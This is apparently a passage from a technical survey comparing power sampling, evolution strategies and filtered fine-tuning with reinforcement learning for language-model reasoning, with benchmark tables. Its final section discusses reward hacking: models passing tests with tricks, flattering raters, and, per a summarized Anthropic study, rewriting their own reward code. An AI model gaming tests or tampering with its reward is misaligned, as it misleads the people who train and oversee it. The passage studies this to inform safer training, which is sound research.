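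Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with B and then chooses equally among three endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model begins with A only 16% of the time, because B is the likelier first token. Power sampling begins with A 84% of the time, because the answer that starts with A is the likeliest complete answer. It can therefore avoid a likely first token that leads only to unlikely answers.

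Karan and Du draw such answers with the block-by-block Metropolis-Hastings procedure that projection sampling later adapted, but they don't start from an expert's solution. If the base model proposes rewrites at its normal temperature, the sampler always accepts a more probable version and accepts a version half as probable with probability 1/8.

The procedure can produce an answer that ordinary sampling rarely gives. Suppose one correct text has a probability of 1%, and the other 99% is spread evenly over 10,000 wrong texts. With $\alpha=4$, the correct text becomes almost certain. But if one wrong text has a probability of 2%, it becomes 16 times as likely as the correct one. Power sampling helps when correct answers are individually more probable than wrong ones, but it doesn't check whether they are.

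Karan and Du tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. They report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, which has the kind of problem used in GRPO's training, and beat it on the programming benchmark HumanEval, with more varied answers across repeated attempts. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, support part of this but say the original sampler takes a lot of compute and is slow to converge on its target. Their version concentrates the rewriting where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. It reached 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran up to 12.6 times as fast.

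Power sampling did badly in a test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with normal sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and with greedy decoding. The table gives single-attempt accuracy (%).

| Problems | Greedy | Normal sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |

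Power sampling did not improve results on the larger set, and on the 30 problems from 2025 it did no better than greedy decoding, which takes far less compute. With 16 blocks of text and ten rewrites per block, generating one answer of the maximum length takes as much compute as generating more than 40 ordinary ones. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable, so a sampler that favours probable text may well produce more of it. A variant that rewrote only at selected positions solved 24.2% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 30.0% for normal sampling.

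These results suggest that power sampling is good at drawing out a model's most likely reasoning but poor at discovering reasoning the model rarely uses. Some of the gain on easier tests may also come from steadier sampling, since the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored very differently in studies that used different prompts and temperatures. A developer could still use a verifier to remove the confident errors from power-sampled answers and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that the power sampling is done only once.

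### Random changes to the weights

Evolution strategies are the hardest test for the argument about data collection, because they produce new answers without relying on random token choices. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. One iteration works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a different random vector $\varepsilon_n$, scaled by $\sigma$, to each copy's weights.
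2. Have every copy answer training questions with greedy decoding, and score the answers.
3. Rescale the 30 scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving $Z_n$.
4. Move the original weights towards the copies that did well:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}Z_n\varepsilon_n.$$

The method needs no backpropagation, which saves a lot of memory, but it needs a reward and new answers from every copy at every iteration.

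Changing the weights could help because it can make a certain kind of step more likely throughout an answer. Suppose a solution requires the same unusual kind of step ten times, and the model takes that step 10% of the time. Sampling token by token from the original model would produce the solution about once in ten billion attempts. An altered copy that takes the step 80% of the time would succeed in about 11% of attempts with the same sampling. Whether random changes to billions of weights often produce useful changes like this is an empirical question, and Qiu and colleagues don't know why 30 copies are enough.

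They tested the method on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, giving every method the same number of scored training questions. The table shows accuracy (%). For GRPO, it shows the result from the better of two group sizes.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
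| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed PPO and GRPO on every model using the same settings throughout, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. Reinforcement learning barely improved the smallest model. They argue that the model wrote too few good answers for PPO or GRPO to learn from, while changing its weights produced better models to build on.

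Other results make that explanation doubtful. Samineni and colleagues used GRPO to raise a Qwen2.5 model of the same size from near zero to 37.7% on Countdown. Their puzzles and prompts may have been easier, but a very low starting score evidently doesn't always prevent GRPO from learning. Qiu and colleagues also don't report how many puzzles the original models could solve in several hundred attempts, so those models may already have been able to find some of the "new" solutions. Countdown is a narrow test with short answers, and a model can improve on it a lot by learning one systematic procedure.

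Even if the advantage of evolution strategies is real, it supports the argument more than it refutes it. They still maximise expected reward, averaged over randomly altered copies of the model. Their update is a policy gradient in which the random action is a choice of weights instead of tokens. If all 30 copies score the same, the model learns nothing, as with GRPO. The main change is where the randomness enters, and therefore which answers the model produces during training.

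The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that change, because evolution strategies also update the weights differently. A cleaner experiment would generate answers with the altered copies and then train the original model on them with GRPO, correcting for the mismatch between the models. Most of the advantage would remain if it came from the answers, and it would disappear if it came from the update.

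### The reward can still be exploited

A faulty reward is still a danger when another objective replaces the policy gradient, and filtering can make an exploit much more common. Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly in 10% of attempts and passes the tests with a trick in 1%. If RFT fits the accepted answers perfectly, the share of attempts that use the trick rises from 1% to 9%. On a problem that the model never solves properly, every accepted answer uses a trick, so the share rises to 100%. A GFlowNet with the same reward has nearly the same target as RFT. Searching harder on unsolved problems makes a reliable checker more important, because an exploit may be easier to find than a solution.

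In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They used both PPO and expert iteration, a form of filtered fine-tuning. In a small share of trials, models that had completed the whole series rewrote the code that computed their own reward, which no training task had taught them to do. Because the experiment included filtered fine-tuning, the problem isn't limited to policy gradients.

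Qiu and colleagues got more encouraging results from evolution strategies in 2025, when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct one. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any penalty and produced no such strings in four runs per setting. They also changed the model less. At a reward of about 0.88, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.27 with evolution strategies and 1.38 with GRPO.

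Qiu and colleagues suggest that an exploit survives this kind of training only if it still works after small random changes to the weights. That could rule out a fragile trick, such as one particular string of symbols. But many slightly altered copies of a model could share a broader habit, such as flattering a rater or printing the expected test outputs, so a test on answer length gives little reason to expect the same protection against such habits.
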